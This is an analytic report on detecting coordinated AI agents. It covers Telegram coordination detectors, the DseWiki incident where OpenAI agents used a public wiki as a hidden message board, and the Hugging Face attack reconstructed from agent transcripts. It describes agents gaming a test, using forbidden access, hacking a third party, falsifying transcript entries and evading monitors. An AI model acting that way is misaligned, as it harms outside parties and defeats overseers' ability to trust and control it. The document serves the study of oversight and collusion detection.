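Much of this is a forecast. Andrea Baronchelli, who co-wrote the article, writes in *AI: the swarm is here* (2026) that the July attack on Hugging Face showed agents coordinating, but not that swarms have manipulated an electorate. He also notes that a group may spread its plan over many agents and files, so no single record contains all of it.

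Genuine movements are a separate problem, because their supporters also post the same slogans at the same time. Results from Telegram show that false alarms can affect some groups much more than others. During the first two weeks of the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, the detector based on similar wording flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels but only 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. The Israeli figure is imprecise because it covers only eight channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that the detectors were most likely to flag channels that relay the same sources.

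Schroeder and colleagues accept that the distinction is hard. They suggest that platforms look at whether accounts are authentic and independent, which would spare platforms from ruling on whether claims are true. But similar posts and timing can't show who is behind an account. The teenagers who reserved seats at Trump's rally were real people, and they were coordinating. A platform would need to decide which of these facts matters before choosing a detector.

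Schroeder and colleagues also argue that imperfect detection can be worthwhile if it makes campaigns more expensive. The Telegram experiment gives this some support. Rewording posts required little sacrifice, but to evade the meaning-based detector, channels had to push the story only a quarter as often. An operator might make up for that with more accounts. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that swarms could also learn to imitate the statistics of real movements.

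Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend human review and separate error rates for each political community. They also suggest, without having tested it, that looking at account history, changes in network position and the direction of influence could help distinguish a campaign from the people it has persuaded.

### Who has the data

| Evidence | Data needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Account features | Creation date, profile, activity counts and sample posts | The platform; often outsiders too |
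| Graph of follows and replies | Links of each account and its neighbours | The platform; outsiders only where these links are public |
| Coordination network | Content and time of many accounts' actions over the same period | The platform; outsiders if they can download public posts in bulk |
| Common operator | Login addresses, devices and payments | The platform and other service providers |
| Common instructions | The agents' prompts and private messages | The operator; sometimes the company that runs the model |

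Researchers' access to data varies between platforms. Telegram let Antonakaki and Ioannidis download 1.07 million messages from public channels through its official interface, but their data included no private groups or direct messages. Posts on Telegram spread by forwarding instead of through a follow graph, so the detectors from TwiBot-22 would not transfer directly. Telegram publishes no data on the accounts it removes, so outsiders have no confirmed campaigns to test their methods on.

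Platforms have the most data but don't always have a reason to use it, because fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose mandatory, continuous monitoring with public audits. They warn that governments could use such rules to punish selected platforms, and suggest enforcing them commercially, for example by removing noncompliant platforms from app stores.

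## The German wiki incident, reconstructed from outside

In late August 2026, the researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd searched for AI agents that were operating on the open web without permission. They asked a language model what kinds of websites such agents might be able to write to, and checked its suggestions. One suggestion led them to DseWiki, a German programming wiki covered in messages from agents that called themselves OpenAI models. Von Arx, Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published the discovery on 4 September as the Nightingale Collective. Their report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, counts about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names.

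The programmer Simon Willison set out the main dates in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) on the day the report appeared. The table follows his account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test links on the practice page of another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents begin to leave lists of links on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A volunteer moderator notices and starts cleaning up |
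| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order, and make backup copies under names that start with ZZZ |
| 22 June | Agent activity drops to zero |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |

The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), so almost everything new on it came from the agents or the moderator fighting them. Most monitors instead have to find a few true cases among a great many innocent ones. The agents' messages would have been much harder to spot on a busy site.

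### What the edits recorded

| Question | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents write? | The text of the edits, including deleted pages recovered from the wiki's history | The agents' reasoning and any private messages |
| Who wrote it? | The name given with each edit | The number of running agents, and which names belonged to the same one |
| When? | The time of each edit | When an agent read and used a message |
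| From where? | Network addresses, many of them at Microsoft's Azure cloud service | The customer who was renting the machines |
| Why? | Messages about timed questions | The agents' instructions and scores, and whether the task was part of training or of an evaluation |

For the Hugging Face incident, Redwood Research could quote the agents' own reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI has had that for the wiki.

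The evidence took little effort to collect because the wiki's software had kept the history anyway. Willison fitted the published data into a 68-megabyte database, but these data contain less than the investigators saw. Murtuza analysed them in a single-author preprint of October 2026 and found only five different partial network addresses, each attached to one name. Other analysts therefore can't use addresses to check whether many names came from one machine.

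### Signs of coordination in the messages

The investigators' case for coordination rests mainly on the content of the messages. In passages quoted in Clark's *Import AI 472* (2026), they report that agents asked one another for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. The agents seem to have been answering research questions in several rounds. A Bulgarian news report, 24 Chasa's *„ОупънЕйАй“ призна за злоупотреби на нейни агенти с германски сайт*, adds from the investigators' analysis that agents had far less time to answer from the second round on, and that some received questions others had already answered. An agent that found a correct answer on the wiki could therefore skip a search it didn't have time to do.

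Similarity between the agents explains some of what happened. Copies of one model with one task would look up the same statistics and might each think of leaving notes on an old wiki. But similarity doesn't explain the posts that only make sense if their writers expected other agents to read them. In one post that Murtuza reproduces, an agent confirms a result from the third round and asks the next cohort for its status. On 19 June an agent warned of the deletions and told others where to go "if this page vanishes".

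The backup pages are weaker evidence. All the agents could see that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, so several copies of one model might have independently decided that a name starting with ZZZ would last longest. An analyst could test this by checking whether agents made such pages only after reading the warning. However, the public data record only edits, so they would miss any agent that read the warning without editing the page.

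Willison also asks how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. He suggests that if they were in training at the time, the training may have rewarded agents that used the wiki, so later ones started out knowing where to look. The agents would then have reached the same site because they were similar, though what they wrote to each other there could still be coordination. To test his suggestion, OpenAI would have to compare versions of the model from before and after the relevant training.

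The investigators also couldn't see the agents' scores. The log is good evidence that agents offered each other answers, but it doesn't show how many agents used those answers or how much they gained.

### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

The investigators had three reasons to think the agents were OpenAI's. About half the names referred to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Public server logs also placed much of the activity on Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. And activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the wiki, as Nolan (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message*.

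The names are the weakest evidence, because anyone can type any name on an open wiki, and one agent signed with a look-alike of the moderator's username. Azure has many customers besides OpenAI. The visits are stronger evidence, since staff of an unrelated company would have had little reason to look at a dormant German wiki the day before the agents stopped editing. Still, the agents may have stopped because their task ended that week, and the burst of edits in July shows that the stop was not permanent.

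OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own. Its statement, printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents*, refers to the incident as one "where our agents wrote to several internet sites". In the statement, OpenAI didn't say how many agents were involved, what their task was, when it found out, or whether it shut them down. OpenAI said it had regarded the incident as similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed.

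OpenAI also promised a framework for reporting such cases, and published it on 17 September with six incident reports. Going by the descriptions in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026), all six concern cases other than the wiki incident, though two involve agents that opened unauthorised channels to one another. OpenAI has confirmed whose agents were involved in the wiki incident, but the public account of what they were doing still comes from the agents' own posts.

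The investigators thought the wiki agents probably used a different model from the one in the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026). OpenAI also called the two incidents unrelated. Their dates overlap, so an outsider who relied only on timing and operator could easily have mistaken the agents in both for one group.

### Following the agents to other sites

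Volunteers soon found similar messages elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search the web for the same odd names and reused phrases. He belongs to a volunteer group that has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Most of these finds are a handful of posts, many lack independent confirmation, and nobody has traced most of the sites to a particular company. Reuters reports that investigators' counts differed but were all above ten.

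*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the sites. On a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. On simple text-sharing pages, they exchanged more than 100 messages about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. Byrd told Nolan that some of the newly found activity came before the period the original report covered and some came after.

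The DseWiki log is therefore only part of a larger record, and probably not a random sample of it. An agent that stopped editing there may have moved to another site, and two agents that never shared a page there may have talked elsewhere.

The evidence linking the sites also varies in strength. Reuters says investigators matched identical strings of data, similar usernames and questions on the same obscure subjects. A long identical string posted on two sites at about the same time is hard to explain without a common source. A shared username is weaker evidence, because copies of one model may invent the same name, and a shared question may only mean that two agents had the same task. This search method is also more likely to find agents that resemble those already found, so it would probably miss a swarm with ordinary names and a different task.

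### Testing the edit log against chance

Murtuza used his permutation test to look for coordination in the timing of edits alone. He counted cross-agent pairs, which are two edits made to the same page close together in time under different names.

His first test was circular because he had already dropped every same-agent pair, a step that makes sense only for drawing a network of contacts. Shuffling the names could therefore only lower the count, so even a log from agents that had no contact with each other would have produced the same p-value of about 0.0005. With 2,000 shuffles, that is the p-value when none of them matches the real count (1 ÷ 2,001).

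The corrected test chose pairs without looking at the names and used a 24-hour window. Murtuza left out eight pages that nearly every visitor edits, and repeated the test for names with at least 1, 3, 5 and 10 edits. The last column follows from his totals.

| Fewest edits per name | Pairs | Cross-agent | Same-agent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61,784 | 94.37% | about 3,480 |
| 3 | 42,362 | 91.96% | about 3,410 |
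| 5 (main test) | 27,162 | 88.55% | 3,110 |
| 10 | 9,306 | 78.70% | about 1,980 |

Every row has fewer cross-agent pairs than chance predicts, with the same p-value of 0.0009995. That is 2 ÷ 2,001, the lowest value a two-sided test with 2,000 shuffles can give, so the p-values don't show whether the effect is stronger in one row than in another. Murtuza takes the falling percentages to mean that busier agents return to their own pages more. But part of the fall comes from removing rare names. A name with a single edit can't form a same-agent pair, so this removes mostly cross-agent pairs.

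A share of 88.55% can be below chance because the main test has 606 names. If all had edited equally often, a randomly chosen pair would join different names about 99.85% of the time. So even if all 27,162 pairs had been cross-agent, the total would have been only about 40 above the number expected by chance. Murtuza accepts that the test has limited power to detect moderate coordination.

Editing sessions lower the count of cross-agent pairs, as a small example shows. Suppose agents A, B, C and D each build a page in four edits, and another agent then passes on an answer there in a fifth. The edits on the four pages run AAAAB, BBBBC, CCCCD and DDDDA. Each page has ten pairs of edits, and only the four that include the last edit are cross-agent, so the total is 16 of 40 pairs, or 40%. If the names were shuffled at random among the 20 edits, the average would be 79%. The test would show far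 fewer cross-agent pairs than expected by chance, even though agents passed on an answer on every page.

The result means that agents often edited a page several times in a row, which they could do while coordinating or working alone, so it doesn't contradict the relay messages. The test also misses any agent that reads an answer and leaves without editing, even if that agent benefited most.

A fairer null model would keep each agent's sessions intact. An analyst could shift each agent's sequence of edits by a few hours, chosen at random, much as Riedl shifted sequences of guesses, and count how often different agents edit the same page within minutes of each other. Longer shifts would be misleading, because the whole swarm was busy in the same week, and a shared deadline would then look like coordination. Merging each run of edits by one agent into a single item would repeat the original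 mistake, because neighbouring runs on a page belong to different agents by definition, so every pair of neighbours would be cross-agent before any shuffling.

Murtuza himself suggests the Quadratic Assignment Procedure, an established test for networks. It puts the ties between agents in a table and shuffles the rows and columns into the same new order, so each agent's ties stay together when the labels move.

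### Names and running agents

All these tests treat each name as one agent. The published data contain 3,103 labelled identities, but no one outside OpenAI knows how many instances were running. An agent could use a new name for each round. Several instances could also share a name, since copies of a model asked to pick a name for a research task might well all choose "OpenAIResearcher".

The two errors bias the cross-agent share in opposite directions. The share comes out too high when one agent uses several names, because its session looks like an exchange between agents, and too low when several agents share a name, because their exchange looks like one agent's session. In the example, if each run of four edits came from two instances that shared a name and made two edits each, the log would look the same, but the true cross-agent share would be 80% instead of 40%. We can't tell from the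 names which error is larger on DseWiki, but the instance identifiers in OpenAI's own records could show it.

### Searching for relay messages

Murtuza also searched the text of the edits for signs of communication, but his first attempt nearly missed them. He looked for ordinary English words such as "message", "send" and "reply", and found them in only 33 of 13,692 edits. He began to suspect the search terms when the count stayed at 33 after he corrected an earlier error and added 3,175 edits, including those to the wiki's front page, where the investigators had found many of the messages they quote.

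He then read a sample of the posts and found that the agents had their own vocabulary. In the full set of 14,591 edits, 2,868 contained the word "relay", 3,058 referred to a numbered round and 3,592 had a signature line with an agent's name. With these and similar terms, the search flagged 4,320 edits, or 31.6% of the 13,692.

To check the new search, Murtuza examined 132 of the flagged edits. Every one contained at least one of the more reliable terms, so none had been flagged only because of something like a stray "@" in a web address. This suggests that few flagged edits are obvious mistakes, but it provides little evidence about messages the search still misses, because he drew the sample from edits that had already matched. A list of words taken from this wiki would also work poorly on another wiki, where agents may use different words.

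The figure of 4,320 may overstate the number of separate messages. Wikis usually store the whole page each time someone saves it. If these data contain those full copies, a single relay message on a page that agents edited ten more times would be counted eleven times. Comparing each version with the previous one would fix this by showing which words each edit added.

### Hub pages, exclusive labels and failed joins

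A few busy pages can dominate a count of pairs. One page with 1,000 edits in a day has as many pairs as 11,100 pages with 10 edits each. Restoring the eight hub pages that Murtuza left out multiplied the number of pairs by about 20 and raised the cross-agent share to 95.17%. But two agents that both edit a welcome page may have nothing else in common.

Deleting hub pages from the data altogether is also a mistake. The busiest hub was apparently the wiki's front page, with 2,327 edits under 342 names. The agents kept overwriting it, and the moderator restored it at least nine times. Murtuza first removed it from every analysis and so lost one of the most important pages in the incident. He later excluded it only from the pair counts and the analyses that depend on them.

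His first set of labels had a different fault. He gave each edit one label, by the first rule that fitted, and the broadest rule claimed most of the edits before the program reached the narrower ones. Four of the categories came out at exactly zero. He then let each edit carry any number of labels, with these results:

| Label | When an edit gets it | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | The page's previous edit was by another name, within 24 hours | 61.90% |
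| Communication | The text contains the agents' relay vocabulary | 31.6% |
| Discovery | The edit creates a page | 29.21% |
| Adaptation | The edit comes within seven days after a deletion of the same page | 3.02% |
| Exploitation | The edit cites a web address, and the log records a success on that page at about the same time | 0.69% |
| Persistence | The edit is the first to re-create a deleted page | 0.45% |
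| Probe | The text or the log shows the agent testing something | 0% |

The figure for probes remains zero because the log doesn't link those events to any page or name. "Coordination" overstates what the first label shows, since the label would also apply to two strangers who edited a welcome page on the same day.

Editing sessions seem to be clearly more common than chance would predict, but not the main activity on the wiki. Murtuza describes single agents building long pages as the dominant pattern in his pair statistic. In the table, however, 29% of edits create a page and another 62% follow an edit by a different name, so at most 9% can continue a run by the same name. These figures include the hub pages, where runs are probably rarer.

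Murtuza also grouped the 606 names by their mix of labels and found two moderately distinct clusters (silhouette score 0.525). Names in the larger cluster had more relay messages, while names in the smaller one had more edits and more central positions in the network. Like Yee and Koh's clusters on Moltbook, these are roles, and a team could contain both.

Joining the files also produced false zeros. One file listed pages by title alone, while another put the name of the wiki in front, so none of 5,217 deletions matched a page. Taken at face value, this would have meant that agents never edited a page after its deletion. After Murtuza reconciled the page names, 3,969 matched. He had also dropped agent names with few edits before looking for responses to deletions, which removed the agents most likely to appear once, restore a page and disappear. A third fault came from a standard software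 tool that inferred the date format and silently discarded dates that didn't fit, 3 of 903 in a test file.

Searches for re-created pages failed until Murtuza looked through all the fields in the data and found one that already linked re-created pages to the deletions they followed. The field marks 62 edits, made under 53 names, that each restored a page the moderator had deleted. This label is more reliable than his others because it doesn't depend on a guess about timing or wording, but it doesn't show whether those agents were answering a call for help or had each noticed that a page they needed was gone.

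### Edits after a deletion

With the deletions matched, Murtuza compared the number of edits to each page in the seven days before and the seven days after its deletion. Pages averaged 0.6 fewer edits afterwards (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷). He reads this as a sign that deletion more often discouraged further activity on a page than provoked it.

The drop is real, but the agents might have stopped editing those pages anyway. Someone has to create a page before a moderator can delete it, and most pages on this wiki received only a few edits. If an agent writes a list of links on Monday and never needs it again, and the moderator deletes it on Tuesday, the comparison records one edit before and none after, even though the deletion had no effect on the agent.

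Nearly all the agents also went quiet on 22 June, so pages deleted in the days before had no edits for most of the following week, for reasons unrelated to the pages. Some activity moved to the backup pages and perhaps to other sites, which would also appear as a decline in the deleted page's count. The tiny p-value doesn't resolve these problems, and it is probably too small, because one moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the same swarm was reacting to all of the deletions.

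The moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, which allows a better comparison. Suppose the sweep had reached the letter M one evening, so that pages starting with L had just been deleted and pages starting with N were still there. The first letter of a title probably has little to do with how much agents needed the page. If agents edited the L pages less than the N pages over the next day, the deletions would be the likely cause. The analyst would have to leave out the ZZZ pages, since agents chose those names to escape the sweep, and would also need to count the agents' edits on the rest of the wiki to see whether they had merely moved there.

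## The Hugging Face incident, reconstructed from the developer's records

The investigators of the German wiki had little more than the agents' public edits to work from. After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers worked at OpenAI, where they studied the agents' private messages, reasoning text and command records.

The attack grew out of a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass, and found that they could leave messages for one another in a store of software packages they all used. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack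 on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their report on 26 August.

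### What each record contributed

The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts. A transcript is the record of one agent's inputs, reasoning text, messages and tool calls (commands to other programs). Most were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the word pieces a model processes).

| Record | What it could show | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Message board | What agents wrote, and often to whom | Who read a message, and anything agents sent elsewhere |
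| Reasoning text | Why agents joined, hesitated or refused | Reasons an agent did not write down |
| Tool records | What agents did, including which messages they read | Exact times, and the truth where agents had falsified entries |

The board held 1.2 million entries that followed the agents' naming convention for messages, but 87% of these were pieces of files, because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of parts. The investigators wrote text patterns to recognise the pieces and tried to reassemble them. They ended up with about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, so there were about 17 times as many entries as actual files and messages.

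The transcripts did not include times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time, for example by running a command that displays the date. They tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them from neighbouring ones. The median error was 12 seconds over about 139,000 tests, but the largest was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the typical error is probably larger away from those clusters. The investigators can't always tell from these estimates which of two agents acted first.

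### Checking for missing agents

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much of the attack these covered, the investigators later drew 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. It estimated the true share at roughly 30%, so the transcripts left out most of the attack.

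For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from that week that contained the board's address and found 1,196, many of them new. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and found the author of 99, though for six of these they couldn't find the action that sent the message. They conclude that agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the messages. With one miss in 100, the true share could be from about 94.5% to nearly 100%.

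This check required both the messages and the transcripts. Some messages had no matching transcript, which showed that the transcripts didn't cover every agent. The transcripts showed that agents had also communicated outside the board. One earlier board had been active for about five hours before the main one began. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the software store.

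The transcripts also show that each name on the board usually referred to one agent, though at least one agent used another's name by accident. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this for the German wiki. On 13 July, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had written them, but fewer than 1% of the week's messages were signed.

The 700 attackers are about 58% of the 1,200 agents on the board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. Some of the others had already stopped running. Including agents that had no chance to join would mislead an overseer who wanted to know how readily agents join an attack.

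An agent's task was a useful clue to whether it would use the board. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An overseer could have started by inspecting the agents with unsolved tasks before reading any messages, though the tasks alone would not have shown coordination.

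### Reading the transcripts with a language model

Three people couldn't read this much text in six days, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They ran twelve searches over all the transcripts, each for one type of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. For each section of a transcript, the model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote summaries. The count of 700 attackers comes from one of these searches.

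The investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The model produced over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check thoroughly.

They did find serious errors. The model left a lot of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. When one agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model, asked to review the case, thought the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

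The investigators could not rule out deliberate misreporting either. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to describe the conduct of its own copies and their partners, since it was one of the two models in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have noticed them. Misreporting is less likely to affect counts from a simple text search, such as the 1,200 agents on the board, than the model's judgements about motives.

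### Roles, teams and shared projects

Messages on the board were full of abbreviations and hard to understand on their own. The investigators therefore had the model pick out the most important messages that agents wrote and read in each section of a transcript, summarise them in context and match readers with writers. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages into 56 kinds of work. It often confused attempts to deceive the scorer with attempts to alter transcripts, so the investigators combined the two categories.

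Agents formed several large projects, some with hundreds of members, and divided the work within them. Some agents handed out work, some took charge of a single project, and some recruited volunteers for risky experiments. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. This successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the successor, sometimes through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

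Some teams consisted of agents with identical tasks, so an overseer could have guessed their members from each agent's task. The larger projects brought together agents with many different tasks, so an overseer would have needed the agents' messages to find those projects.

The experiments provide strong evidence of coordination. Several agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information that only other agents could use. Similarity between agents alone doesn't explain why one would give up its own chance of success after others urged it to. The sacrifice was sometimes smaller than it appears, because many volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

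This account of the teams is incomplete. One of the twelve searches was specifically for team structures, but the investigators didn't have time to read most of its results. They followed particular projects in detail and did not divide the whole population into groups.

The developer's records also can't show how much the attack depended on its leaders. The model identified eleven main coordinators, all of which had stopped by early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. But a large share of the other agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Activity would therefore have fallen even if the coordinators had been unimportant.

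### Why agents joined or refused

The investigators took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment and had the model classify their reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's reasoning text | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
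| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents' reasoning text suggests that most of them joined the attack because they expected to find something useful. However, the investigators did not check the classifications of these reasons in detail, and an agent can follow an assignment without mentioning it. The board contained many assignments, so someone who read only the board could see the attack as a hierarchy carrying out orders.

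Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out. A third decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen login details.

A search for agents that considered alerting a human found between three and six real cases, but none of those agents alerted anyone. Some said it was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone.

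### When one record would have misled

| Evidence taken alone | Likely conclusion | What other evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Many messages mention "PHASEONE" | It is a phase of a project, as the investigators first thought | The transcripts show that it is an agent's name |
| The agent that started the board wrote that many others had discovered messaging at the same time | The agents had the idea independently | They had found its board and copied what they saw there |
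| Two agents set up personal mailboxes about five hours apart | The second copied the first | The second agent's reasoning presents the mailbox as a new idea |
| One agent's transcript contains no trace of two messages | Another agent wrote them | The agent did write them, but a system reset had erased that part of its transcript |
| An agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher | It opposed the attack | It was apparently the agent that had found the first working Hugging Face login details |

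Mailboxes later spread by imitation, when one agent inspected another's mailbox and wrote that it would use this new convention. A count like Yee and Koh's could not have distinguished this case from the two independent inventions.

In the fourth case, the agent itself was confused because the reset had also erased its memory of the messages. It wrote about seeing posts under its own name that it did not remember sending.

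### Falsified entries

Agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task in the intended way, but OpenAI ran no such check. At least a fifth of the agents in the collection showed clear interest in altering their transcripts, and some succeeded. Wijk and colleagues found false tool entries, where the recorded command or its output differed from what had happened, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%).

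The 7% is the share of transcripts with at least one false entry. A much smaller share of entries is false, since the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The transcripts come from agents selected for their part in the board or the attack, so the figure doesn't apply to all the agents in the evaluation. The true share among the selected agents is probably above 7%, because the search missed some cases, including one by the agent that started the board. An earlier search for deception had found none of the falsification.

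The investigators could recognise the tests because the agents discussed them openly in their reasoning text and did not seem interested in falsifying that text. They found no sign of larger deceptions, and argue that if agents had progressed to those, the records would probably also show some moderately ambitious attempts. They accept that a completely successful falsification might leave no trace in a transcript. To check a doubtful entry, an overseer would need a record that the agent couldn't access, such as the log of the server that received its command.

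OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators. Its graders and monitors may read a different log, or the statement may cover only attempts during training, but neither report explains the discrepancy. If the monitors read those transcripts, they can't rely on the tool records alone.

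### The terms of access

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the period to be examined. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded earlier message boards that agents had used during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response.

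OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version had over 100 passages of reasoning text, but the company allowed them to publish only 30 word for word, so they paraphrased others. They say that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions.

The investigators took no payment apart from the computing credits. They admit they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings and praise OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data than it had first planned. In July, OpenAI (2026) presented the work as a third-party assessment that would inform its own report.

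These terms matter much more for judging whether OpenAI should have noticed the group sooner than for judging how large the group was. The investigators had agreed not to examine the first question, so the main account of it comes from OpenAI. On the group's size, they could test for themselves whether the records were complete.

### How OpenAI noticed the group

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
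|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Its report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity made the software store crash, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | It rebuilt the store and resumed the tests on 7 July |
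| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | It investigated and began to shut down the tests |
| 20 July | Login details in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced | It linked its agents to the attack and informed Hugging Face |

Some OpenAI staff therefore knew about a message board two weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not recognise the importance of the agents' communication in early July. The agents started a new board on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until a week after it ended, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

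Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The alerts in June and July came from tools that monitor networks, services and accounts. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning text, but had used it mainly on internal coding agents, not on research runs like these. OpenAI was hardly monitoring agents one at a time in this setting, so the incident is poor evidence that this approach fails to detect groups.

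OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since agents wrote openly about the board and the attack. But OpenAI made the assessment after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the monitor would raise on ordinary runs.

An alarm about one agent also doesn't show how many others are involved. In August, a simple search for the board's address found nearly all of its 1,200 users. A similar search on 27 June, when staff already knew that agents were using a board, could have shown how large that earlier group was.

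## Small groups with known colluders: messages, outcomes and statistical dependence

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no known answers against which to check the model's output about the agents' motives. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides which agents have a reason to collude, and can therefore calculate how often a detector correctly flags them and how often it wrongly flags other agents. The experimenter can also rerun the same task without the collusion.

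Researchers have compared three signals in small groups of this kind, leaving aside detectors that read activations.

| Signal | What an overseer needs |
|---|---|
| Messages | A message log, and a person or language model to read it |
| Outcomes | A way to score every possible result, and a list of suspects |
| Dependence between actions | A record of each agent's actions over many rounds, but no messages or scores |

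### Measuring how far a result falls short

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests both messages and outcomes. Groups of agents work on a cooperative task, a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each agent controls some decisions, each with a fixed list of options, and a formula scores every combination of choices by adding up smaller scores. The agents discuss the task, then make their choices, and should aim for the highest total.

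In one task, the agents play software engineers who each claim one job or skip. The total rises with the number and priority of the jobs they claim, and falls with the cost of doing them and when two agents claim the same job. Each agent's costs are private and depend on its skills and free hours, so the agents have to talk to divide the jobs well. In the other tasks, agents schedule meetings and move patients and supplies around hospitals.

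The group's regret is the best possible total minus the actual total. An agent's regret is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it earned. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders, so a positive value means the suspects made better use of their options.

Suppose four agents choose among jobs worth 10, 9, 8, 7, 4 and 3 points, with a heavy penalty for claiming the same job. The best possible total for the group is 34. A and B collude by falsely telling C and D that the jobs worth 8 and 7 are on hold.

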